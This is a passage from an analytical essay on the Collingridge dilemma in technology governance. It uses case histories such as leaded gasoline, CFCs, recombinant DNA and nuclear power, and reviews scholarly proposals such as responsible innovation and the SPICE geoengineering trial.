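In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become committed to fossil fuels through technologies and institutions that grew up together. Cars, for example, made people want roads, which governments paid for partly with fuel taxes. More roads then led to more driving and more tax revenue. Power companies, unions and university departments also grew alongside the fuels they depended on. Unruh thought this could keep out cleaner technologies even when they had clear environmental and economic advantages. A new energy source would have to compete with existing roads, rules and trained workers, as well as with the price of coal or oil.

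### Too expensive to change, or blocked?

Economic and political entrenchment are easy to confuse, because the companies that defend a technology usually say that changing it would cost too much. They may be right, and they often know the costs better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. To tell the two apart, somebody has to estimate whether the change would be worth its full cost to everyone.

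The broader railway gauge seems to fail this test, since even the engineers who prefer it think conversion would cost too much. By contrast, Britain's small coal wagons stayed in service until after the Second World War, even though the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reports, estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment.

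The railways didn't make the change because collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The rules had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when wagon owners needed protection from the railways, but by the twentieth century they gave the owners power over everyone else. Because of technical interdependence, a railway would also save little until it had replaced a large share of the wagons. The government nationalized the railways and the collieries after the war, and a solution followed quickly.

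This looks like political entrenchment, because the change became easy once the ownership and rules had changed, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way to deliver small loads, although Scott found that few customers benefited from this. Puffert adds that Scott did not count the cost of changing the institutions.

A government can reduce economic entrenchment by making equipment easier to convert, paying for retraining or waiting until old plants wear out. These measures would not have helped much with the wagons, because the owners had a legal right to obstruct the change. Compensation might have worked. If a change is worth its cost, the winners should in principle be able to pay the losers and still gain. But losers who expect payment have a reason to hold out for more, and someone would have to collect the money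 from the ten million people who would each save £5.

### What can loosen an entrenched technology

Technological systems don't keep their momentum forever. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend Hughes's account to old systems, which may reorganize, meet growing opposition or shrink.

A rival firm can sometimes overcome a large lead. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA started selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as evidence that buyers will abandon the leader for a product that suits them better. VHS probably benefited from arriving before video rental shops became important. Those shops later stocked more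 films for the more popular format, which helped drive Betamax off the market.

Substitutes do best when they work with equipment people already own. *Typing Errors* points out that computer users could keep much of their equipment when they moved from Microsoft's DOS operating system to Windows, but had to throw it out if they moved to a Macintosh. Firms can also coordinate a change themselves. North American railways had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, but adopted a common one fairly quickly when demand for long-distance transport grew. Sometimes people switch because the old technology stops working. Farmers who use predatory insects against pests have trouble if their neighbors spray, because the chemicals drift and kill the predators. This can commit a whole district to pesticides until the pests become resistant.

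But competition removes a harm only if the new product doesn't cause it. A better gasoline car can replace every older model without reducing smog.

Some firms have a direct interest in stricter rules. A maker of smoke filters gains from a law that requires power stations to install them, and it has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbyists. This avoids Olson's problem, but the filter maker will want the law to require filters even where a cleaner fuel would be cheaper.

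Harm can also create organized opponents. An average loss of £5 among ten million people may include two thousand people with lung disease who lose £10,000 each. Those two thousand have a strong reason to organize, and existing unions, churches and medical associations can take up their cause without recruiting members from scratch. But these opponents appear only after people have fallen ill and someone has traced the illness to its source, and by then the technology has usually gained more defenders.

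## Does the history of technology bear the dilemma out?

If the information problem is general, people should rarely have known about a technology's harms while it was new, and if the power problem is general, they should rarely have managed to change a technology quickly or cheaply once it had spread. Leaded gasoline, one of the best-documented tests of both, fits the power problem much better.

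### Early warnings about leaded gasoline

Gasoline engines of the early 1920s were prone to knock, in which part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too soon. Knock wastes power and can damage the engine, and it gets worse as designers raise the compression ratio, which is how tightly the piston squeezes the fuel and air. On December 9, 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline prevented knock. Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, had other candidates, some of them technically better, but lead was cheap, and a penny's worth treated a gallon (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). Midgley estimated in 1923 that GM could earn about $36 million a year from it.

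Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the first warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An official there suggested experiments. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether people were at risk. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, instead asked the manufacturers about the danger. Midgley replied that they had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

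The first people killed by leaded gasoline were workers who made the concentrated lead additive. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Historians' counts of the dead at two other plants range from six to twelve. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. In May 1925 the manufacturers voluntarily suspended sales, and production stopped for more than nine months.

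For most of a year, then, Americans could easily control the product, as Collingridge said people can when a technology is new. It was two years old, its makers had stopped selling it, and cars could run without it.

On May 20, 1925, the Surgeon General brought together more than a hundred people from industry, labor and public health to discuss what to do about leaded petrol. According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, he had planned several days of discussion, including of the alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended in less than seven hours without covering those alternatives. He also told the participants that no federal law would let his service act against the fuel, even if it proved harmful.

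Much of the argument was about who had to prove what. Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the industry, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, but would not give it up on the basis of opinion. A doctor named Touart, who had treated some of the poisoned workers, proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should keep it off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Kehoe's rule won. The public health experts had little evidence about exposure on ordinary streets, and most of the data at the meeting came from the companies or from studies they had sponsored.

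A month earlier, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in a speech that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". (*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates the speech to April 21, though Needleman and Gee place the remark at the conference.) His prediction came close to stating the Collingridge dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge's book.

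The conference asked for an expert committee, which had about seven months to study 252 people, including garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. The committee estimated how much lead the public would breathe partly from a test by the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. The test suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the government must not let the investigation lapse.

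### Forty years of industry research

The investigation lapsed. Kehoe advised the Public Health Service that the industry should pay for any further research, and for about forty years the industry funded nearly all of it. Kehoe directed the main laboratory, at the University of Cincinnati, while serving as Ethyl's medical director. He held that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, and that it is harmless below a threshold far above the public's exposure.

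Kehoe's evidence had a flaw that critics noticed in 1925. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that its presence was normal and not a sign of poisoning. But the second group had also breathed the plant's air. Kehoe then tested people far from any factory, in a farming village outside Mexico City, and found lead in them too. He took this as proof that such levels were natural.

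Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites. He found so much stray lead in his laboratory that he had to invent new ways to keep samples clean. He and his colleagues later measured lead in polar ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies. They concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's villagers had not been a clean comparison either. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, and afterward lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

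Collingridge assumed that a technology's harms become known once it is in wide use. But the wide use of leaded gasoline made its harm harder to detect, because almost nobody was left unexposed for comparison. The officials who decided in 1922 to let ordinary use show whether it was harmful also hadn't arranged for anyone independent to study its effects.

### Engines and refineries built around lead

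While the science made no progress, other technology came to depend on the additive, as McEvoy (1979) describes in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised at Aston. Lead was a cheap way to raise a fuel's octane number, which measures how well the fuel resists knock. Engine designers could therefore raise compression ratios, which gave drivers more power and better mileage. The new engines needed fuel with a still higher octane number, and the cheapest way to supply it was to add more lead.

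By the 1970s most European cars needed premium gasoline rated at about 99 octane. Refineries normally produced fuel rated 93 to 95 and added lead to raise the rating. They could have reached 99 without lead, but only by using more crude oil and energy, and not all of them had the equipment. Lead also protected the valve seats, the metal rings against which an engine's valves close. Many older engines had soft iron seats that wore out quickly on unleaded fuel, though about a third of the permitted amount of lead was enough to prevent this. McEvoy notes that refiners first added lead because they could not make good enough fuel without it, and later kept adding it because doing without it would cost more.

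Ethyl also defended its position in the market. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained its additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop suggesting that leaded fuel was dangerous. Ethyl also refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices, until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940.

Historians disagree about whether lead was ever necessary. Kovarik argues that it was not, because gasoline with 10% to 20% alcohol resisted knock equally well and drivers in about two dozen other countries already used such blends. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend with 30% alcohol. The cost of alcohol is less clear. Midgley estimated that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of the 1926 committee that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents.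 The 1925 conference could have asked for a proper comparison.

### How lead left gasoline

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in three other pollutants from cars: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM planned to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, the company that had invented leaded gasoline, now needed to get rid of it. GM would no longer lose money by doing so, because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

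The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made two sets of rules in 1973, one requiring filling stations to offer unleaded fuel for the new cars and the other gradually reducing the lead in all gasoline to protect health. Ethyl and Du Pont, another maker of the additive, sued over the health rule and won in 1974. They lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the law allowed the agency to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. Touart had argued for precaution half a century earlier. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted the health rule, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* how much it depended on independent scientists.

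American gasoline averaged 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973, and the limit from January 1986 was 0.1 grams. Average blood lead in American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Germany had moved faster, with strict limits in 1972 and 1976. Britain, which had Europe's largest additive factory, was slower. The European Community agreed on unleaded fuel only in 1985, after a British public health campaign happened to coincide with German alarm about dying forests, which made Germany want catalytic converters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits much of the worldwide phase-out to a campaign led by two United Nations agencies.

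The phase-out was slow and the industry fought it hard, as the power problem predicts, but it doesn't seem to have been very expensive. The EPA estimated that removing lead from gasoline would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed a million in a 1973 advertisement. In Germany the cost to the economy was insignificant, and the World Bank later estimated that countries would save more than ten times as much in health care as they spent on switching. Costs stayed low partly because regulators let old cars wear out instead of converting them. Much of the delay therefore looks like political entrenchment, with companies blocking a change that was well worth its cost.

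### Why the early warnings were not enough

Experts foresaw the harm from leaded gasoline before it was in wide use, but control still failed. This suggests that better forecasts alone are not enough to escape the dilemma. Henderson's forecast was good, but the Public Health Service had no power to act on it, and no independent body had the money to follow it up.

The case also shows how much the dilemma depends on the standard of proof. Moving away from leaded gasoline probably became expensive some time in the 1930s. By Touart's standard, people knew enough to act by 1925 at the latest, which left them several years to do so before that point. By Kehoe's standard, they didn't know enough until the 1970s, when change was already expensive. Officials were caught in the dilemma partly because they had accepted Kehoe's standard.

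This doesn't refute Collingridge's more careful claim that early warnings don't inspire enough confidence to justify disruptive controls. The 1926 committee reasoned that way. But the technology's newness was not the only reason for the lack of confidence. GM paid for the government's own animal experiments, under a contract that came to give Ethyl a veto over publication.

Some of the 1925 warnings about leaded gasoline did not come true. Henderson, for example, told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue might release enough gas to drive passers-by mad. The harm that later caused most concern was damage to children's intelligence from low doses of lead. This was hard to demonstrate until the 1970s, when Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 children. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who secretly consulted for Ethyl, had a point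 when he wrote that the case against lead would apply equally to "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life. Banning them all would have stopped many useful products along with leaded gasoline.

### CFCs and car exhaust

Midgley went on to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. This time the information problem was real, because CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable, unlike the refrigerants they replaced, and nobody had reason to suspect them until 1974. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. By then people had used CFCs for more than forty years.

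Governments controlled CFCs fairly quickly. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It at first required rich countries to halve their CFC use, and later amendments turned this into a full phase-out. Binding limits came 13 years after the first serious warning about CFCs, compared with 51 years for leaded gasoline in the United States.

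The producers' interests seem to have mattered more than the two factors usually cited to explain the control of CFCs, which are that only a few companies made them and that substitutes were available. Both factors helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because leaded gasoline also had few producers and possible substitutes. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, could expect to sell the chemicals that replaced them, and it supported international limits in 1986. It apparently saw no such opportunity with lead. Needleman recalled a Du Pont employee telling him over dinner that the company's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million to find a safer additive. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the difference between the two cases.

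Independent evidence also mattered. No industry-funded scientist dominated research on the ozone layer as Kehoe had dominated research on lead, and any government could check the measurements that showed the hole.

Car exhaust took longer than CFCs to control. Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to it in the early 1950s, but Congress did not order 90% cuts in emissions until 1970. In between, the Air Pollution Foundation, an ostensibly independent research group, reported that catalytic converters would be prohibitively expensive. Carmakers began fitting converters to new American cars in 1975.

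Collingridge was too pessimistic about how far the car's entrenchment would make smog hard to control. The catalytic converter required changes to only one part of the car and one ingredient of the fuel, and left roads and towns as they were. A small number of carmakers could install it as they replaced their models. But no such device deals with dependence on oil or the way cars have shaped cities, and those effects remain about as hard to change as Collingridge said.

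Calling these cases successes also leaves out the harm people suffered in the meantime. People in Los Angeles breathed smog for decades. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066, and lead from car exhaust is still in the soil of many cities. Late control worked for CFCs partly because the ozone layer can recover. If the damage had been permanent, the same 13 years might have been far too long.

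### Recombinant DNA

The first gene-splicing experiments posed the opposite problem, because they were easy to control but experts disagreed about whether they needed controlling. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, these included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

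This is close to what Collingridge recommended. The decision was easy to reverse, the researchers kept learning, and the rules loosened when the fears faded. It also caused little disruption, since the strictest pause lasted less than a year and affected few laboratories.

The circumstances were unusually favorable, though. Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that public agencies fund much scientific research and can attach conditions to the money, and that researchers in a new field tend to know one another. There was also hardly any industry to object. Genentech, one of the first companies founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976. In 1925, by contrast, the Public Health Service had faced three of the largest companies in America.

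No one can be sure that the precautions prevented anything, either. If the experiments were harmless, the result would have been the same without a pause. Even if they were dangerous, the scientists may have been lucky rather than good at assessing the danger. Parson concedes that when knowledge is this poor, a risk assessment may be little more than a ritual before a gamble. The same doubt applies to the particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN. A few experts feared that the colliders might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth, but assessors judged the risk negligible, and no such reaction occurred when the machines ran.

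### Parson's six types of risk

Parson reviewed about forty years of experience, mainly with environmental, health and safety risks, and sorted the risks into six types. He thinks rich democracies have managed three of these types well and three badly.

| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed well** | | | |
| Familiar harms from new technology | Common air pollutants, industrial waste | Good, because the materials and their effects are familiar | Contested, but usually catches up |
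| Complex systems with built-in precaution | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Weak, because serious failures are rare and complicated | Strong, with few operators and many safeguards |
| Extreme risks from research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very weak, with experts divided on whether there is a risk | Very strong, because funders can stop the work |
| **Managed badly** | | | |
| Newly discovered ways of causing harm | Smog, CFCs, hormone-disrupting chemicals | Arrives late and is disputed at first | Hard, because the product is already in wide use |
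| Harms that depend on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Weak, because behavior is hard to predict | Hard, because rules must govern behavior |
| Weakly defined technologies | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI | Weak, because one name covers many different risks | Hard, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade |

If Parson is right, a society can cope with a risk when it has either good knowledge or strong control, and gets into trouble when it has neither. Collingridge described knowledge and control as changing over a technology's life, but in this table they depend at least as much on the kind of risk. For example, a new power station that emits a familiar pollutant does not pose the dilemma, even when it first opens.

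The fifth type is the closest to Collingridge's original worry. Researchers can study a chemical's toxicity in a laboratory, but not how teenagers will use smartphones. The usual remedy for a pollutant also doesn't work, because the same device may be helpful or harmful depending on its use. Regulators then have to restrict what people do with it, and such rules are harder to enforce and more likely to interfere with people's freedom. Parson cites past attempts to limit the risks from firearms as an example of this difficulty, whether the rules target the weapon or its owner.

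Parson's verdicts depend on what counts as success. CFCs are on the bad side of the table because he is judging how slow and contentious the process was, although many people regard the Montreal Protocol as the greatest success of environmental diplomacy. He accepts that society gradually brought most such harms under control. On the good side, he admits that regulators of familiar pollutants often fail in their first attempt or two. They tend to succeed later, as the pollution grows and engineers show that controls are affordable, but this helps only if nature doesn't collapse first.

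Leaded gasoline doesn't fit the table well. Lead was a familiar poison and chemists could measure it, which should put it in the first row, yet control took half a century. Parson acknowledges that climate change doesn't fit well either. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and he blames the continuing dispute mainly on interests opposed to controls. In both cases people knew enough to act, but organized opponents prevented them from doing so.

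The table is also much easier to fill in afterward than in advance. In 1930 CFCs would have looked safe and had no entry, and they moved into the fourth row only when Molina and Rowland published. Parson chose his cases by hand, as nearly everyone who writes about the dilemma does, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. Historians write much more about disasters and narrow escapes than about technologies that people feared for no good reason, and they can't write about harms nobody has noticed yet. A fair test would start from a list of new technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, then record when people learned of each harm and what it cost to deal with it.

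### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power is the most surprising of the successes Parson cites, because Collingridge thought it showed the dilemma at its worst. Parson argues that nuclear operators never needed to know exactly how a disaster would happen. They assumed that parts would fail and people would make mistakes, and built several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to a catastrophe. Airlines do the same. Both industries also track minor failures closely, which lets them learn about rare accidents from common ones. This approach works without perfect knowledge, though it probably makes them more cautious than they would otherwise need to be.

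Parson supports this with death tolls. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. Projected radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident also round to zero, but only because the authorities evacuated the area. The evacuation killed about fifty vulnerable people by Parson's count, and far more by later official counts. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and Parson cites a projection of 4,000 later cancer deaths.

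He then imagines replacing America's coal plants with Soviet reactors of the Chernobyl type. Even with three such disasters a year, he writes, the country would save thousands of lives. His own figures give a saving of about 1,100, since three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people and he puts deaths from coal at 13,200 in 2010. The comparison also depends on how many cancer deaths are projected. Published estimates for Chernobyl go well above 4,000, and at 9,000 deaths each, two disasters a year would kill more people than coal did. The simpler claim that nuclear power has so far killed far fewer people than coal holds up better.

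However, a good safety record doesn't settle Collingridge's main complaint, that a mistaken investment in nuclear power is very expensive to correct. A reactor can run safely for forty years and still have been a mistake to build. Built-in safeguards may make this problem worse, since each one adds to the money already spent. Parson also excludes two dangers from his favorable verdict, the diversion of nuclear material into weapons and the disposal of high-level waste, for which the United States still has no permanent site.

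## What do scholars of technology dispute in the dilemma, and what do they propose?

Many scholars of technology doubt that missing knowledge is the main obstacle to early control. One reason is that leaded gasoline spread even though experts had predicted its harm. These scholars mostly agree with Collingridge that established technologies are hard to change, but they think he misdescribed the period before a technology is established, and they propose ways to influence it while engineers are still developing it.

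### Steering from the inside

In 1984 Ron Johnston argued that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Asle Kiran made a similar point in 2012 in a study of telecare, the remote care of patients at home, in the Netherlands. Both reject a picture in which engineers finish a machine, society receives it, and a government outside the process decides whether to restrict it. They argue that customers, regulators and users influence a design throughout, and that the design changes what these people want. For instance, a video link that a hospital installs for medical checks could end up mattering to patients mainly as company. If people are still working out what a device is for while they use it, its history doesn't divide neatly into "early" and "late".

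Collingridge answered Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this reply somewhat defensive, but they point out that Collingridge had already written about criticizing the institutions that produce inflexible technologies in the preface to a 1982 book.

The dilemma survives this objection fairly well. It requires only that a technology become hard to change before people know enough about its effects, even if there is no sharp boundary between the two stages. Technologies also become entrenched, as leaded gasoline did, in large part because technology and society shape each other. The critics are more persuasive about who steers a technology. Engineers make hundreds of small choices before a product is finished, and other people can influence those choices without passing a law.

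*Constructive technology assessment*, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, tries to do this. Traditional technology assessment usually ended in a report to a parliament. The constructive kind brings users, regulators and critics into the design process. Johan Schot and Arie Rip described three ways of doing so in 1997:

- **Technology forcing.** A regulator sets a requirement that no existing product can meet, as Congress did for car emissions in 1970.
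- **Niche management.** People try out the technology in a small, protected setting, such as a fleet of electric vans in one town, and learn from it before it has to compete in the open market.
- **Alignment.** Developers and the people their work will affect meet regularly while the design can still change.

Niches are close to the small, reversible steps that Collingridge recommended, and they share the weakness that some harms appear only at scale. A town that tried fifty cars in 1908 would not have discovered smog. Regular meetings work only if companies let outsiders in and the outsiders have some influence. Insurers and campaign groups have some influence because they can give or withhold credibility. Ordinary citizens have less, and Genus and Stirling find that constructive technology assessment has mostly involved researchers, funders, firms and officials.

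### Judging a technology by its purpose

The people who pay for a technology usually know what they want it to do, even if nobody can foresee its effects. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt argue that society can therefore assess these goals early. They think practical goals now guide even research that people used to call basic, and they call this way of doing science "technoscience". Funders write such goals into their programs years before there is a product, so the public can debate whether a goal is worth pursuing without waiting for a forecast of side effects.

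This helps most when people object to the goal itself, as many do with research on new weapons. It also helps when people can tell from the goal how widely a product will be used. General Motors planned to sell its additive to as many motorists as possible, so anyone who knew the plan could work out that lead would end up in busy streets. The same approach would not have helped with CFCs, because people debating the goal in 1930 would probably have welcomed a safer refrigerant.

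People also use technologies for purposes that their inventors never considered. In *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones gives the example of Wonga, a British company that made short-term loans online. Wonga later agreed with the regulator to write off £220 million of loans to people who could not afford them. It had checked customers' credit automatically, using hardware and software that came out of years of public and private research. The researchers probably did not have payday lending in mind. Jones adds that perhaps they should have, since pornography, gambling and loan sharking tend to be the first businesses to exploit a new technology.

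### Not knowing what to aim for

A government may also understand a technology's likely effects but not know which of them it wants. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, argues that Germany is in this position with self-driving cars. He reviewed existing research on five kinds of knowledge listed by the philosopher Armin Grunwald and looked for the most serious gaps. The five kinds are knowledge of how the transport system works now, what might happen to it, what people want from it and why, what cars mean to people, and which policies work.

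Schippl found that researchers understand the possible effects fairly well. In many studies, they expect traffic to grow once cars can drive themselves, and they show that the effects depend largely on whether people own the cars or share them. If people own them, some passengers will give up buses and trains. Operators will then lose income and cut services, which will drive away more passengers. If people share them, operators will save the cost of drivers and can run small vehicles more often, especially in the countryside, so public transport could improve.

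The more serious gap was in goals. Nearly everyone in Germany supports "sustainable mobility", but people have argued for decades about speed limits, parking spaces and car-free streets. German law requires the transport sector to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 48% between 1990 and 2030, and the government wants 15 million electric cars on the road by 2030. Neither target settles how much people should drive. Germany's 2021 law on automated driving requires a technical supervisor who can intervene remotely. One supervisor can watch several vehicles, so the law suits shared fleets, but the government didn't connect it to any plan to expand them. Schippl argues that even perfect knowledge of the consequences would not solve this problem. He wants the public and politicians to agree on a vision for transport now, before private self-driving cars become entrenched.

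When politicians agree on what they want from a technology, officials can concentrate on how to achieve it. Most German and EU politicians want more electric cars, for example, so officials can concentrate on chargers and sales targets.

The argument works for self-driving cars partly because they are joining an old transport system. People have known for decades that cars cause congestion, accidents and pollution, so researchers know what to look for. Schippl contrasts self-driving cars with technologies such as nanotechnology, blockchain and AI, whose uses he considers too varied to predict. He thinks people still need to know much more about how those might be used.

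The disagreement about goals may also be an effect of entrenchment. Schippl cites research on two German states with large car industries, where people's view of their home as a car state makes change harder. Another study found that car-centered stories dominate the German entertainment programs it examined, including a popular crime series. If cars have shaped what Germans want from transport, the lack of agreement about self-driving cars is partly a result of the power problem with conventional cars.

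A shared vision can commit a whole country to one mistaken idea. Critics of Germany's federal transport plan say the government forecasts traffic and then builds roads to carry it, which resembles Collingridge's hedging circle in electricity. It therefore seems safer to agree on a result, such as fewer car journeys in cities, than on the technology to achieve it.

### When the technology changes the standard

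Agreement on goals may not last, because using a technology can change what people value. Kudina and Verbeek (2018), in *Ethics from Within*, describe a moral version of the dilemma. When a technology is new, people don't yet know its effects and can judge it only by their existing values. By the time they know the effects, living with the technology may have changed those values.

Kudina and Verbeek's example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. Google sold it to early testers from 2013 and withdrew it from the consumer market in 2015. Kudina and Verbeek examined how people talked about privacy in online discussions of the device. They found that people were working out new meanings for privacy as well as applying the ideas they already had. For example, someone who had never minded phone cameras might realize, on meeting a camera in a pair of glasses, that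 she had relied on seeing people raise their phones. Being able to notice a camera then becomes part of what she means by privacy.

Kudina and Verbeek recommend a modest form of anticipation based on studies like theirs. Researchers can observe how values begin to shift when a technology first reaches the public, even though they can't predict what people will value in thirty years. Such studies cost little and can be done before much depends on the technology. The evidence from Google Glass is limited, though, because people who comment online are not a representative sample of the public and few people ever owned the glasses. Because the product failed, nobody can check whether early reactions predicted how people would feel after years of daily use.

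It's also unclear whether the earlier or the later values should count. In the early twentieth century, many Americans thought that city streets belonged to people on foot, and blamed drivers when cars killed children playing there. Motoring groups campaigned against this view and helped popularize the word "jaywalker". Within a generation, most people accepted that pedestrians should keep out of the way. A regulator using the older standard would have restricted cars much more. People who held the newer standard had more experience of cars, but they had learned that standard partly from those who sold cars.

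This weakens the case for waiting until the effects are known, because people may get used to a harm in the meantime and stop counting it as one.

### Who are "we"?

Collingridge asked whether "we" can get technology to do what "we" want. In *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018) complain that he never made clear who "we" are. They propose a second dilemma alongside his, about how to match research and innovation to the needs of groups that want different things. This problem remains even if everyone knows what a technology will do.

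They illustrate it with smart electricity grids, which can vary the price of power over the day and control heat pumps and car chargers remotely. A household saves money if it can run its appliances when power is cheap. A family with a sick person at home may not be able to wait, and a poor family may not be able to afford the new equipment. Planners could correctly forecast that the average bill would fall and still overlook the people whose bills would rise. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the organizers of some trials treated householders' habits as barriers to the technology rather than as something to study.

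Ribeiro and colleagues admit that they use "dilemma" loosely, to mean a difficult situation rather than a choice between two equally bad options. It's perhaps better to treat their point as a separate question that Collingridge left mostly unanswered. He wanted interest groups to share power and hold vetoes, but Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the affected groups in advance or how weaker groups would be heard.

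A fair procedure still faces the information problem, because people have to know something about a technology's effects before they can tell whom to consult. In 1922 nobody could have invited the children whose intelligence leaded gasoline would later damage, or known to invite someone to speak for them.

Genus and Stirling propose judging innovators less by predicted results and more by how they make decisions now, including how open and reversible those decisions are. They would rather expose disagreements than push everyone toward a consensus. They also warn that public consultations can have little influence on decisions. Organizers choose whom to invite and what to ask, and the important commitments are often made elsewhere before the consultation begins.

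### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

Two movements in research policy combine several of these remedies. One is *anticipatory governance*, which David Guston and his colleagues at Arizona State University developed largely around nanotechnology. Researchers imagine several plausible futures instead of predicting one, members of the public discuss them, and social scientists work alongside scientists in the laboratory. The aim is to prepare society to respond while it can still manage the technology.

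*Responsible innovation*, whose advocates so often cite Collingridge, is the closely related European movement. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, give it four dimensions and apply them to the purposes of research as well as its products:

- **Anticipation** means asking what the research might lead to, including effects that nobody intends.
- **Reflection** means that researchers examine their own aims and assumptions.
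- **Inclusion**, which some versions call deliberation, means listening to the public and to others with an interest in the research.
- **Responsiveness** means changing the direction or pace of the work because of what the first three turn up.

Advocates accept that innovation can go wrong for reasons other than ignorance. Soft Machines reports four examples from René von Schomberg, who helped shape the European Commission's approach. Companies pushed genetically modified crops on Europe without much reflection. The Dutch neglected basic ethical principles when they introduced electronic patient records. Governments adopted airport security measures mainly to be seen doing something. Only asbestos, the fourth example, was mainly a failure of foresight and precaution.

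The best-known trial of responsible innovation was in a British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Public research councils paid for it from 2010. The scientists wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as they do after large volcanic eruptions. Most of the work was done in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned an outdoor test. A balloon over a disused airfield in Norfolk would hold up a hose one kilometer long, and a pump would spray a little water from the top. A working system would need a hose about twenty times as long.

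The water was harmless, so ordinary safety reviewers would have had little to discuss. People worried about the test's purpose. Some feared that governments would feel less pressure to cut emissions if engineers seemed able to cool the planet. This is the kind of objection Liebert and Schmidt had in mind, since anyone could raise it without knowing how the technology would turn out.

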